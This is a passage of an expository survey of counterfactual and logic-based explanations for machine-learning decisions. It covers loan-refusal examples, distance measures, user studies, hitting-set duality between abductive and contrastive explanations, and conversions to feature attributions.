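When a decision has dozens or thousands of valid alternatives, the lender, or a programmer who chose the software's default settings, usually selects the few that the person sees. In an example from *Fair and Adequate Explanations* (Asher, Paul and Russell, 2020), a bank refuses a loan to a woman who earns €50,000 and truthfully tells her that she would have got it with €100,000. It may also be true that she would have got the loan on her present salary if she had been a man, but the bank can leave that out without lying.

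If a counterfactual explanation doesn't mention a protected feature, that doesn't show that the model ignores it. The same is true of an abductive explanation. In Wachter and colleagues' experiment with law students, the closest alternative for the Black students in their examples changed their race to white as well as their exam score, which exposed the model's dependence on race. For the white students, it changed only the score, so a white student who saw only his own explanation would have had no sign that race mattered.

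Asher and colleagues treat the exchange as a game because the explainer may not want to cooperate. They think an adequate explanation must resolve what puzzled the person and expose any bias that could harm her. The lender has reasons to do neither, and could choose alternatives that involve buying its own products or are so demanding that few applicants come back.

Showing several alternatives helps only if the lender doesn't select all of them. Mothilal and colleagues use the same search settings for everyone because they see a problem in varying them between people. That stops a lender from tailoring the search to an applicant, but the lender can still pick settings that suit its own interests overall. FACE's removable links and DiCE's permitted ranges give the applicant some control if she can use them herself. An auditor's most direct test is to fix every feature except the protected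 one and use a solver to check whether the decision can change. If it can, the lender has treated the applicant differently because of that feature, whichever alternatives it showed her.

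## How close the alternative must be

For the refused applicant, a clean record and a guarantor are equally close alternatives, since each changes one yes-or-no feature. Ties like this are rare when the features are amounts of money or numbers of loans. Someone then has to decide how many euros of extra income count as much as one fewer loan, and that decision can determine which alternative an applicant sees.

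### Measuring a change

The usual measures of the difference between an instance x and an alternative x′ are:

- the number of features that differ, which measures sparsity;
- the L1 distance, which adds up the sizes of the changes: |x1 − x′1| + |x2 − x′2| + …;
- the L2 distance, which is the length of the straight line between the two: √[(x1 − x′1)² + (x2 − x′2)² + …];
- a scaled version of L1 or L2, which first divides each change by a number for how much that feature varies between people.

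*Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) summarizes why Wachter and colleagues suggest L1 distance scaled by the median absolute deviation (MAD) as a default. L1 tends to keep the number of changes small, and a few extreme cases hardly affect the MAD. A feature's MAD is the median distance of its values from their median. For five people who earn 20,000, 30,000, 40,000, 50,000 and 500,000 euros, the median income is 40,000 and the MAD is 10,000. The standard deviation is about 186,000, almost entirely because of the highest earner.

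Suppose income has a MAD of 10,000 euros and the number of open loans has a MAD of 1. The bank would approve an applicant if she earned 4,000 euros more and had one fewer open loan (option A), or if she earned 12,000 euros more (option B).

| Distance | Option A | Option B | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of changed features | 2 | 1 | B |
| Raw L1 | 4,001 | 12,000 | A |
| Raw L2 | 4,000 | 12,000 | A |
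| Scaled L1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | B |
| Scaled L2 | 1.08 | 1.2 | A |

The loan barely affects the raw distances, because one loan counts as much as one euro. The raw distances also depend on the units. If the bank recorded incomes in units of 10,000 euros, raw L1 would be 1.4 for A and 1.2 for B, and the ranking would reverse. Scaling removes the dependence on units, but the distances then depend on who is in the data. With a MAD of 7,000 euros, perhaps from a branch where incomes are more alike, option A would be closer by scaled L1 too, at 1.57 against 1.71, even though the applicant and the model would be the same.

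Scaled L1 and scaled L2 can give different closest alternatives because L2 squares each change, so one large change adds more distance than several small ones with the same total. Suppose a model's score rises by 2 points for each scaled unit of income and by 1 point for each scaled unit of debt repaid, and an applicant needs 2 more points. By L1, the closest alternative raises her income by 1 unit and leaves her debt unchanged. By L2, it raises her income by 0.8 units and repays 0.4 units of debt. L1 therefore usually produces shorter lists of changes.

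The MAD doesn't work for yes-or-no features. If 60% of applicants have a clean record, coded as 1, the median is 1 and more than half the applicants are at distance 0 from it. The MAD is therefore 0, and the program can't divide by it. The programmer has to choose another scale for such features, and depending on that scale, a feature like sex or a clean record will appear in many explanations or in hardly any.

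### The closest possible world

Philosophers faced the problem of closeness first. Freiesleben explains that in David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker's theory, "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world in which S holds. For example, "if she had a clean record, she would have got the loan" is true if, in the closest world where the applicant's record is clean, she still has her steady income and so the bank approves her. A world where her record is clean but she has lost her income, and the bank refuses her, doesn't count because it differs from ours in one more respect.

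Lewis tried to specify what makes worlds close. He said they should share the same laws of nature, avoid widespread violations of them, and keep the facts identical for as long as possible. Beyond that, differences in particular facts matter little. He later admitted that similarity was still the weak point of his theory. His criteria don't help us compare 12,000 euros with a loan.

Wachter and colleagues kept the idea of the closest world but deliberately left open how to measure closeness, noting that philosophers had never agreed on a measure. In their view, the right measure depends on the case, including what the person can do, which features can change, and what the law requires the lender to disclose.

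They also borrowed the idea of sensitivity from the theory of knowledge. Under this condition, a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. Their variant treats the model as the believer and is used to find which facts its belief depends on. The result describes the believer and need not be true of the world. For example, someone may trust a colleague because he is a Capricorn. She would then trust him less if he had another star sign, even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty. In the same way, the closest alternative shows what a model's decision depends on, even if that dependence is unreasonable.

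### Reading a changed feature as a cause

A person who is shown an approved alternative will probably assume that every change in it contributed to her refusal. Freiesleben argues that this assumption is safe only if the alternative is as close as possible. Suppose a lender's model ignores sex, and a woman learns that a man with an income 12,000 euros higher would have got the loan. This is true, but a woman with that income would have got it too, so the explanation makes sex look like a cause when it isn't. Such an alternative gives conditions that are sufficient for approval but doesn't show that each one was necessary. The alternative (0,0,1) from the DiCE example has the same fault, since it makes giving up a steady income look helpful.

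Freiesleben's argument is sound, but it supports a weaker condition than minimal distance. The reader is protected if no change is superfluous, meaning that the changed features form a contrastive explanation, and no amount is larger than it has to be. Under L1 and L2, scaled or not, the closest alternative meets this condition, because undoing a superfluous change or reducing an excessive amount would bring it closer. Counting the changed features rules out superfluous changes but not excessive amounts, since a raise of 50,000 euros counts the same as one of 12,000. Alternatives that aren't the closest can also meet the condition. If neither the smaller raise nor the repaid loan in option A is enough alone, both changes are necessary, and she can interpret A causally just as she can B, whichever is closer. A lender therefore doesn't have to settle on the one right distance to avoid misleading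 people about causes.

Plausibility may still be a reason to include a change that isn't needed to alter the model's decision. In Van Looveren and Klaise's house example, adding floor space along with the bedrooms makes the house realistic but hides whether the extra floor space was needed to alter the decision. Such an explanation should mark which changes alter the decision and which only keep the example realistic.

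### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

Freiesleben also uses closeness to distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples. He starts from alternatives, meaning all inputs that the model decides differently from the instance, and defines two special kinds:

- A counterfactual is an alternative at the smallest possible distance from the instance.
- An adversarial is an alternative within some chosen distance ε of the instance that the model also misclassifies.

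An adversarial example may be further from the original input than necessary, since an attacker only needs it to be near enough to go unnoticed. But Freiesleben thinks the more important difference is that an adversarial example must be misclassified. With a perfect classifier of handwritten digits, the closest image to a given 3 that it classifies as a 9 would really be a 9. That image is a counterfactual for the 3, but no adversarial example exists because the classifier never makes a mistake. With an imperfect classifier, one image can satisfy both definitions.

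Browne and Swift hold that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are formally the same and differ in whether the features mean anything to people. An applicant can understand a change in her income, but people learn little from a change in the brightness of one pixel. Wachter and colleagues had given two other reasons why adversarial examples make poor explanations: they use unsuitable distances that spread tiny changes over many features, and they aren't possible worlds because no real image looks like that. Browne and Swift reply to the first with experiments in which changing a single pixel usually made a network misclassify an image. That change is as sparse as possible and people can see it, yet it explains nothing. They reply to the second that adversarial images still fool networks after being printed and photographed.

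Freiesleben answers that researchers have also built attacks on tabular data with meaningful features, and that several methods produce understandable alternatives for images. Both observations are evidence against using meaning to distinguish attacks from counterfactuals. Browne and Swift also claim that an alternative explains something only if people can interpret what has changed. This seems right, and neither observation counts against it.

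Freiesleben's distinction between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples is hard to apply to loans. He accepts that an input without a true label can't be adversarial. Browne and Swift observe that a model that decides who gets credit creates the outcome instead of predicting one that somebody could check independently. If the altered application describes an applicant who doesn't exist, nobody can find out whether she would have repaid, so nobody can establish that approving her was a mistake.

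Pawelczyk and colleagues, who showed that the Wachter search and two standard attacks can coincide on a linear score, set definitions aside and compared what the methods return. If the score has slopes w and an applicant is m points short of the target, the shared solution changes her features by

m × w / ‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared slopes. For slopes of 2 and 1 and a gap of 2 points, the changes are 0.8 and 0.4, the L2 answer in the example above. On data about incomes and bail decisions, Pawelczyk and colleagues then ranked the features by how much each method changed them. The rankings from counterfactual searches and attacks of the same family had average correlations of 0.90 to 1.00. One family follows gradients, and the other searches within a generative model that has learned what real cases look like. Between the families, most correlations were between 0.6 and 0.9.

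This agreement depends partly on the set-up. The experiments used L2 throughout and let every feature change, whereas Wachter and colleagues recommend scaled L1, which changes only income in the example. The results therefore establish that the two kinds of search nearly coincide when they use the same distance. The comparison doesn't address whether the altered applications were misclassified, which is Freiesleben's test.

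### When the applicant wants to act

For recourse, an alternative's distance matters only as a rough estimate of the effort it would take. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether a distance can represent effort if each person has her own weights. They add up

wi × |xi − x′i| / rangei

over all the features, where wi stands for how hard the person finds it to change feature i. In a pilot, 20 crowd workers imagined being refused a loan in 20 scenarios, and each time chose between two ways to get it. One way was closer by plain distance with all weights equal, the other by a weighted distance for which the researchers had guessed the weights. The participants chose the first about 64% of the time.

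Choudhury and colleagues present this figure as evidence that plain distance fails, since a coin toss would achieve 50%. It is at least as much evidence against the guessed weights, which did worse than no weights. The participants disagreed widely about which changes were hard. One would rather move from a private employer to a government job than borrow less.

In the main study, 41 people each took part in two interviews of about an hour. In the first, they chose between pairs of alternatives in 25 loan scenarios, and a statistical model estimated each person's weights from these choices. The second interview included 15 new scenarios in which one alternative was closer by the plain distance and the other by the personal distance. On average, people chose the alternative with the smaller personal distance 80.2% of the time.

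Participants also had limits on how much they could change. One would not accept any alternative with a credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. Another could not realistically get a raise of more than 20% without changing jobs. For someone with that limit who earns 50,000 euros a year, option B is useless because it requires a 24% raise, even though it changes only one feature and is closer by scaled L1.

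Choudhury and colleagues combine the two findings in a rule that discards every alternative exceeding one of the person's limits, then picks the remaining one with the smallest personal distance. The rule predicted 27 of 32 choices in which both options were acceptable. They acknowledge that those choices came from the same interviews that suggested the rule. All the choices were also hypothetical, and people may judge effort differently when they actually have to repay a loan.

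The risk that the lender retrains the model is another reason to prefer a more distant alternative, especially if the change would take years.

### When the applicant wants to object

Minimal distance is useful to someone who thinks a refusal was wrong, because it can provide evidence about what the model depends on. Wachter and colleagues argue that, with the kind of distance they use, an alternative that changes a person's race shows that her treatment depended on race. If the change of race were unnecessary, undoing it would produce a closer alternative that is still approved, so the original could not have been the closest. When an alternative is merely near, or a program included it to make the set of alternatives more varied, someone has to undo the change of race and run the model again to find out whether that change was necessary.

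The applicant's reason for complaining matters more than the distance, though. If she believes the bank has recorded one loan too many, she needs to see the decision for her application with the correct number of loans, even if a raise of 500 euros would be a smaller change. If she suspects discrimination, she needs an alternative that changes her sex or ethnicity. The search is more likely to find one if the distance measure treats such changes as small. Freiesleben cites a method whose distance measure concentrates on protected features for this purpose. A lender that wanted to hide discrimination could make the same changes count as very large. It could easily present this choice as a technical detail, because the MAD gives no usable scale for yes-or-no features.

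One person's alternative is weak evidence about a whole lending policy. Wachter and colleagues expect large statistical analyses to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions do.

### Closeness against plausibility

Making an alternative more like real cases normally requires larger changes. Developers disagree about whether this makes the alternative more plausible. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) distinguish the views that plausibility depends on closeness to the original, on representativeness, or on prototypicality. A representative alternative falls within the range of the data, while a prototypical one resembles a typical member of the new class. For example, a sloppily written 5 may be representative without being prototypical.

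Many developers assume that alternatives resembling real cases help people more. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, expected this too, and tested it with a game called Alien Zoo. Players look after a pack of aliens and feed them up to six leaves from each of five plants. A good diet makes the pack grow and a bad one makes it shrink. The players don't know the rule, which is that growth increases with the amount of plant 2, provided that the diet also contains either one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. The other two plants have no effect.

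The game had 12 rounds. After every second round, players saw their last two choices, each with an alternative diet that would have given a better result. One group saw the closest better diet. For the other group, the program could choose only from diets in the model's training data, so the alternatives tended to be further from the player's choice. Kuhl and colleagues recruited 100 novices online and kept 74 after checks for attention and data quality, 40 in the first group and 34 in the second.

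Players who saw the closest diets had significantly larger packs in the last two rounds, by about 0.7 and then 1.1 standard deviations, although the difference between the groups over the whole game was not significant. The late gap probably overstates how much more they had learned. Each round multiplies the existing pack by a growth rate, so even a modest advantage in diet accumulates.

Players shown the closest diets did not know the rule any better. After the game, all players judged which of the five plants were relevant, and guessing would give 2.5 correct answers. The group shown the closest diets averaged 2.9 and the other group 3.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups rated the explanations almost equally helpful, at 3.7 and 3.6 on a five-point scale. So the closest alternatives helped people act, but there was no sign that they helped people describe the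 model.

Kuhl and colleagues suggest several reasons for this result. A small difference is easier to take in, and the feeling of having only just missed a better result may motivate people. Novices also don't know what aliens normally eat, so a realistic diet looks no more realistic to them than any other. This last reason applies only to readers without background knowledge. A doctor who sees an altered patient record may notice at once that no such patient exists and dismiss the explanation. The experiment is a good argument for closeness when people are learning how a model responds to small adjustments, but it offers much less guidance for domains they already know.

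### Looking for faults in an image classifier

An engineer can use alternatives at different distances. The closest image that changes a network's prediction shows how small a change can mislead it. If that change is invisible, the network is fragile, but the image doesn't reveal what the network has learned about digits. A larger change can reveal this. In an example Freiesleben discusses, altered images of a digit show that a network distinguishes a 6 from a 5 mainly by the line at the lower left. Implausible alternatives are also useful. Images further beyond the decision boundary tend to fool other models too, so they may reveal a weakness that several networks share.

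Delaney and colleagues studied how people would correct such mistakes. They gave 42 participants a simple drawing tool and showed them handwritten digits that a network had misread. Participants learned the network's answer and the right one, for example that it had taken a 5 for a 3, and then edited the image to help the network recognize the 5. One group received only this instruction, while another also had to make the smallest possible changes. In a pilot, five more people did a similar task with misclassified doodles. The researchers then compared the edits with alternatives from four search methods, including the Wachter objective and Van Looveren and Klaise's prototypes.

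People made larger, meaningful edits rather than minimal ones, bringing the image closer to a typical member of the correct class. Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer explanations based on prototypes to small changes near the decision boundary.

That conclusion goes a little further than the experiment supports. The participants drew corrections, which aren't necessarily the images they would learn most from. They also had a reason to exaggerate, since a person can't see where a network's decision boundary lies among hundreds of pixels and so would sensibly draw a very clear 5 to make sure the program recognizes it. The result does show that a minimal change to an image is unlike anything a person would offer as a correction. It doesn't contradict Alien Zoo, where each feature was a number of leaves and players could see and copy even the smallest change.

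### Computed distance and human ratings

Developers mostly compare their methods by computed scores, such as the number of changed features or the L1 distance. According to a survey that Delaney and colleagues cite, only 36 of 127 papers on counterfactual explanations included a user evaluation. The lack of user evaluations would matter little if people valued what the scores measure.

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, correlated seven computed measures of alternatives with ratings from 167 people in an online panel. The 85 alternatives came from three datasets, about edible and poisonous mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease. Each participant rated 12 of them for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. These five ratings were so closely related that the researchers also averaged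 them into one quality score. The computed measures included the number of changes, the L1 distance from the instance and, as a measure of plausibility, the average L1 distance from the five nearest training cases.

Across all 85 alternatives, only one of the seven measures, the trust score, correlated significantly with the quality score, at 0.31. The trust score compares the alternative's distance from its new class with its distance from the nearest other class. Its correlation accounts for about 9% of the variation in the ratings. The other six correlations, including those for both L1 distances and the number of changes, were below 0.1 in size. Most of the statistical models that predicted ratings from several measures combined did worse than guessing the average rating.

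The separate datasets gave conflicting results:

| Dataset | Alternatives | Correlations with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 30 | −0.38 to −0.64 for several measures, including both L1 distances and the number of changes |
| Obesity levels | 30 | 0.37 to 0.52 for the trust score and two measures of which features change |
| Heart disease | 25 | None significant |

Liedeker and colleagues interpret the mushroom result as a preference for fewer and smaller changes, but it may show the opposite. Their questionnaire coded "definitely yes" as 1 and "definitely no" as 4, so a lower number is a better rating, and the averages they report seem to keep that coding. If the correlations keep it too, a negative correlation means that people liked larger changes better. The main finding holds either way, because the relation between distance and ratings differed between datasets.

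The study could also have missed correlations weaker than about 0.5, because it used only 25 to 30 alternatives per dataset. And every alternative came from Van Looveren and Klaise's method, which is designed to produce close and plausible ones. A sample that included very distant or absurd alternatives might have produced stronger correlations.

Studies find much clearer patterns when they ask people about the qualities of an explanation instead of computing them. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) analysed ratings by 206 people, who each judged 30 scenarios. Satisfaction depended most on feasibility, meaning whether a person could carry out the suggested changes, and on trust that the changes would lead to the promised result. Even without these two, ratings of qualities such as completeness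 and fairness explained 58% of the variation in satisfaction. Some of this agreement is expected because the same person gave all the ratings for a scenario, and someone who likes an explanation tends to rate it well on everything. Still, the importance of feasibility fits the personal limits that Choudhury and colleagues found. None of the ratings measures distance, so the study can't show whether people would accept a larger change if it were feasible.

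Rating patterns in that study also differed with machine learning experience (p = 0.030) and medical background (p = 0.016). But Domnich and colleagues tested six background variables, and neither result would remain significant after the usual correction for multiple tests.

None of these studies varied closeness and expertise together. Alien Zoo used novices in an invented world, and Liedeker and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for domain experts. An experiment that showed doctors and lay people the same decisions, with both close and typical alternatives, could test whether closeness still helps readers who know what a realistic case looks like.

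## Deriving one kind of explanation from another

A program that has computed one kind of explanation can often use it to find another. Abductive and contrastive explanations can be converted into each other exactly, but conversions to and from attributions either need extra conditions or lose information.

### Hitting-set duality

The refused applicant at (1,0,0) has one abductive explanation, {record, guarantor}, and two contrastive explanations, {record} and {guarantor}. The abductive explanation contains one feature from each contrastive one, so it is a hitting set of them. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with every set in the collection, and it is minimal if removing any of its members would leave some set without a shared member. Ignatiev, Narodytska, Asher and Marques-Silva proved in 2020 that the abductive explanations of a decision are exactly the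 minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces the result to Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faulty systems.

The proof starts from the fact that a set of features S is sufficient for the decision exactly when changing the other features can't alter it. If changing the other features can alter the decision, some minimal subset of them can, and that subset is a contrastive explanation that shares no features with S. So S is sufficient exactly when it contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, which is the definition of a hitting set. An abductive explanation is a minimal sufficient set, so it is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations.

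The converse works the same way. Changing the features in a set can alter the decision exactly when the features outside it contain no abductive explanation, that is, when the set shares at least one feature with every abductive explanation. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) uses a similar argument for instances with some feature values unspecified.

The approved applicant at (1,1,1) has two abductive explanations, {guarantor} and {income, record}. Overturning her approval requires changing at least one feature in each, so she would have to lose the guarantor and either her income or her clean record. Her contrastive explanations are therefore {guarantor, income} and {guarantor, record}.

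It follows that a feature occurs in some abductive explanation exactly when it occurs in some contrastive one, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) points out. If a lender's model used sex the way the bank uses income for this applicant, changing her sex alone would not reverse the approval, so an audit that varied only the protected feature would find nothing. Sex would still occur in a contrastive explanation alongside another feature, so an auditor also has to look for contrastive explanations with more than one feature.

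### Listing every explanation

Duality also makes it possible to list all the explanations of a decision instead of just one. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) applies the method to finite automata, simple machines that read a string of characters and accept or reject it.

In each round, the program takes a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations found so far and tests whether it secures the decision. If it does, it is a new abductive explanation. If it doesn't, the remaining features can alter the decision, so the program extracts a new contrastive explanation from them. It skips any candidate that contains an abductive explanation already on the list. For the applicant at (1,1,1), a run could look like this:

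| Features fixed | Do they secure the approval? | New explanation |
|---|---|---|
| none | No, the bank refuses (1,0,0) | contrastive: {record, guarantor} |
| record | No, the bank refuses (0,1,0) | contrastive: {income, guarantor} |
| guarantor | Yes | abductive: {guarantor} |
| income, record | Yes | abductive: {income, record} |

No candidates remain after the fourth round, so both lists are complete.

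A complete list can be enormous. If a decision has 20 contrastive explanations of two features each, and no two of them share a feature, then each way of choosing one feature from every pair gives an abductive explanation. There are more than a million of these.

Cuartas Granada and colleagues tested the method on network-traffic signatures, DNA sequences, mazes and randomly generated automata. They report averages of 50 abductive and 255 contrastive explanations. Runs that finished took around 20 seconds on average, but roughly 1,000 maze problems reached the ten-minute limit. Testing each character alone first helped on most of the other tasks, because a character that can alter the decision by itself belongs to every abductive explanation. Automata are also a favourable case because checking whether a set of characters is sufficient takes only polynomial time, whereas each check on a neural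 network may be a hard problem for a solver.

### Counting explanations to get shares

With a complete list, a program can calculate an attribution by counting. Cuartas Granada and colleagues use a measure called formal feature attribution:

FFA(i) = number of abductive explanations that contain feature i / number of abductive explanations.

For the refused applicant, income scores 0 instead of the puzzling +1/12 it had under Shapley values, and the record and the guarantor each score 1. But the scores add up to 2, so they don't divide the output among the features. They also have no sign, so they don't show whether a feature helped or hurt.

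Cuartas Granada and colleagues call the measure unbiased. It doesn't depend on which explanation a program finds first, but it gives every explanation the same weight, however many features the explanation contains. For the approved applicant at (1,1,1), all three features score 1/2, even though the guarantor alone is enough to secure the loan. With all eight applicants as references, her Shapley shares are 5/24 for the guarantor and 1/12 for each of the other two features.

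One of their own examples shows how misleading the count can be. A path of 13 moves fails to get through a maze, and the failure has eight abductive explanations. The last move guarantees failure whatever the other 12 moves are, but it appears in only one of the eight explanations, so it scores 0.125. Move 11 appears in five and scores 0.625. By duality, every correction that keeps the path at 13 moves has to change the last one, so changing only the highest-scoring move would not get the path to the exit.

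Counting contrastive explanations would give a score of 1 to both the last move and the approved applicant's guarantor, and 1/2 each to her income and record. This count seems better for anyone who wants to know what to change.

### From counterfactual explanations to Shapley values

Listing every contrastive explanation may take too long, but a program can instead count how often each feature changes in the counterfactual explanations it has found. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) derives a feature's importance from this frequency. The refused applicant's two nearest approved inputs are (1,1,0) and (1,0,1). Income changes in neither, and the record and the guarantor change in one each, so the frequencies are 0, 1/2 and 1/2.

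If the same two inputs serve as references, her Shapley shares are 0, −1/2 and −1/2. The sizes match, and the minus signs appear only because the loan example codes a refusal as 0. Albini and colleagues code the decision under explanation as 1, so their shares are positive. They prove that the two calculations agree under these conditions:

- The Shapley calculation uses the model's yes-or-no decision instead of its probability score.
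- An alternative that changes c features adds 1/c to the count of each, instead of 1.
- Every alternative is maximally sparse, meaning that returning any of its changed features to the instance's values, alone or together, restores the original decision.

To see why, take one maximally sparse alternative as the reference and switch its features to the instance's values in random order. The model returns to the original decision when the first changed feature switches back, and stays there, so that feature gets credit for the whole difference. Each of the c changed features is equally likely to come first, so each gets 1/c of the credit on average.

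The third condition excludes alternatives with unnecessary changes. Suppose the only alternative is (0,0,1), in which the applicant finds a guarantor and gives up her income. Counting the changed features assigns 1/2 each to income and the guarantor, while the Shapley calculation assigns all the credit to the guarantor.

The two calculations can agree even when the third condition fails. At (1,1,1), the applicant has gained both a clean record and a guarantor, either of which would be enough, and both calculations split the credit evenly between them. Albini and colleagues give a weaker condition that covers such cases, but acknowledge that in practice it amounts to requiring equal Shapley shares for all the changed features.

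They also tested how much the conditions matter, using boosted trees on three datasets about credit and income. For each of 1,000 cases, they used 100 nearby cases as alternatives. Dividing by c barely affected the ranking of features, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. Removing unnecessary changes from the alternatives affected it much more. The rankings before and after had correlations of 0.03 to 0.77 for the frequency method and 0.43 to 0.84 for the Shapley method. Real people differ from an applicant in many ways that have nothing to do with the decision, and a simple count treats all of those differences as important. So anyone who counts changes should remove the unnecessary ones first, even though this can make the alternatives less plausible.

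### From an attribution to a counterfactual explanation

*A Comparison of Instance-level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2020) instead derives counterfactual explanations from feature attributions. Its data record items such as the words in a document or the films a person has watched, and each counterfactual explanation is a set of items to remove. LIME-C and SHAP-C first rank the items with LIME or SHAP. They remove the highest-ranked item and run the model, then remove the top two and run it again, and continue until the class changes or they reach 30 items.

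The ranking determines only the order, and the model's output determines when to stop. This avoids the problem that Bilodeau and colleagues identified, because the method doesn't need to infer the effect of a change from an attribution. It can still return too many items, since the first item stays in the explanation even if the second would have been enough alone. Restoring the items one at a time at the end would remove many of the unneeded ones, but would take more runs of the model.

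Ramon and colleagues compared the two methods with SEDC, a direct search that Martens and Provost introduced in 2014. SEDC tries removing individual items, keeps the most promising removal and then tries removing further items along with it. The comparison covered 13 datasets, each with a linear and a nonlinear model. The table gives the average share of cases in which each method found an explanation within the limits on size and time.

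| Model | SEDC | LIME-C | SHAP-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 99.3% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Nonlinear | 88.7% | 92.7% | 90.6% |

For linear models, SEDC always finds the smallest explanation if it has enough time. With some nonlinear models, no single removal changes the score, so SEDC has to pick an item at random and can use up its 50-step limit on bad choices. On data about Facebook likes, SEDC explained 70% of the nonlinear model's predictions, while LIME-C explained 94%. A higher limit would narrow this gap but take longer.

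SHAP-C had a different weakness. On a fraud dataset, it explained only 75% of the nonlinear model's predictions, because SHAP gave every item a score of zero for the rest. Increasing the number of samples from 5,000 to 7,000 raised this share to as much as 100%.

All three methods gave short explanations, with medians below five items on every dataset. The ranking helped. For the linear model on one dataset, random removal took a median of 30 steps, compared with three for LIME-C and SHAP-C. SEDC had the shortest median time, or tied for it, in 25 of the 26 combinations of dataset and model. But its time grows with the size of the explanation, whereas LIME-C and SHAP-C do most of their computation before they remove any items, so they are most useful for nonlinear models whose decisions are hard to overturn.

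### Necessity and sufficiency

All these conversions compare two properties. A feature is necessary for a decision if changing it would alter the decision, and sufficient if keeping it would preserve the decision. Either can hold to a degree. Mothilal and colleagues measure both as probabilities:

- α is the probability that changing the feature alters the decision, among inputs that have the same value and the same decision.
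- β is the probability of the same decision among inputs that have the same value, which is also an anchor's precision.

For the refused applicant, with all eight inputs equally likely, the values are:

| Feature value | Necessity α | Sufficiency β |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 0 | 1/4 |
| No clean record | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| No guarantor | 1 | 3/4 |
| No clean record and no guarantor | 1 | 1 |

The figure of 1/2 for the necessity of the record is an average over two people. The bank would certainly approve this applicant if her record were clean, but a clean record would not be enough for someone who also lacks an income. She would therefore be wrong to read 1/2 as her own chance of approval with a clean record.

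Mothilal and colleagues used counterfactual searches to check the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest. On an income dataset and a credit dataset, changing only features outside the top three produced more alternatives that changed the decision than changing any of the top three. They conclude that the top features are often neither necessary nor sufficient. The comparison favours the lower-ranked features because there are more of them to combine, but it shows that a short list of top features can leave out many ways of changing a decision.

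*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines the two properties by the model's average output. A set is sufficient if fixing it brings the average close to the output for the instance. It is necessary if averaging over its features, with the others fixed, brings the output close to the overall average. The method looks for a set of limited size that minimizes

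w × (sufficiency gap) + (1 − w) × (necessity gap),

where w sets the balance between the two.

This is a different meaning of "necessary". The refused applicant's income has an α of 0, because changing it would never help her. Under the 2024 definition, only the set of all three features has a necessity gap of zero. The record and the guarantor alone do not, because when they are unknown and her income is fixed, the average output is 0.75 instead of the overall 0.625. Readers therefore need to check whether a set is called "necessary" because changing it alters the decision or because removing it returns the average output to its overall value.

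A sufficient set and a necessary set must share a feature if the permitted gap is less than half the difference between the instance's output and the overall average, and at least one of the sets keeps its property when it gains features. This is a graded version of the rule that every abductive explanation shares a feature with every contrastive one. In a game whose two players are a set of features and the remaining features, and where a player's worth depends on how closely it reproduces the output, a smaller combined gap with w = 1/2 guarantees the set a larger Shapley value.

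An experiment with a network trained to detect bleeding in brain scans illustrates the difference between the two properties. When a scan showed several bleeds, the sufficient sets included one or two but never all of them, while the necessary sets included at least part of every bleed. One visible bleed is enough for a positive result, so removing the evidence means hiding them all. A doctor who saw only a sufficient set might think the network had missed the other bleeds.

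In one scan, covering the whole necessary set left the network's output at about 0.64, the same as its output for an average image. With a threshold of 0.5, the network would still report a bleed, so a necessary set in this sense isn't always a contrastive explanation.

### Five types of counterfactual explanation

In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) classify counterfactual methods using nine axioms, such as always returning an answer or using only values that the instance doesn't already have. They work out which axioms are compatible and which methods satisfy them, and arrive at five types of explanation. A global type covers every instance with the same decision, while a local type covers one instance. The sceptical version of a local sufficient reason must work whatever values the other features take, while the credulous version only has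 to work for one setting of them.

| Type | What it contains | Shortest answers for the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Values that every refused applicant has | no guarantor |
| Local necessary | Her values that alter the decision however they change, if the rest stay the same | no clean record; no guarantor |
| Global sufficient | Values that secure approval for anybody | a guarantor; an income and a clean record |
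| Local sufficient, sceptical | Values new to her that secure approval whatever the rest are | a guarantor |
| Local sufficient, credulous | Values new to her that secure approval if the rest stay the same | a clean record; a guarantor |

Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods are credulous, including those that minimize distance or the number of changes. The sceptical row omits the clean record because a clean record changes the decision only if the applicant keeps her income. A conjunctive counterfactual explanation would include that condition.

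They also prove that no method can always return an answer while using only new values and guaranteeing the result whatever the other features are. Consider an approved applicant who has a guarantor but no income and no clean record (0,0,1). No set of new values guarantees that the bank will refuse her, because even if she loses the guarantor, she might gain an income and a clean record and still get the loan. For yes-or-no features, a sceptical answer exists exactly when changing every feature at once changes the decision, which can be checked with one run of the model.

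Amgoud and Cooper argue that necessary reasons, when they exist, suit people better because they are shorter and there are fewer of them. They didn't test this on people, and local necessary reasons work poorly for amounts of money. Changing a local necessary reason in any way must alter the decision. If a bank refuses someone because her income is low, lowering it further won't reverse the refusal, so her income doesn't qualify. She also needs to know how much more to earn, and she can't learn that from a necessary reason.

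### The cost of sufficient and contrastive explanations

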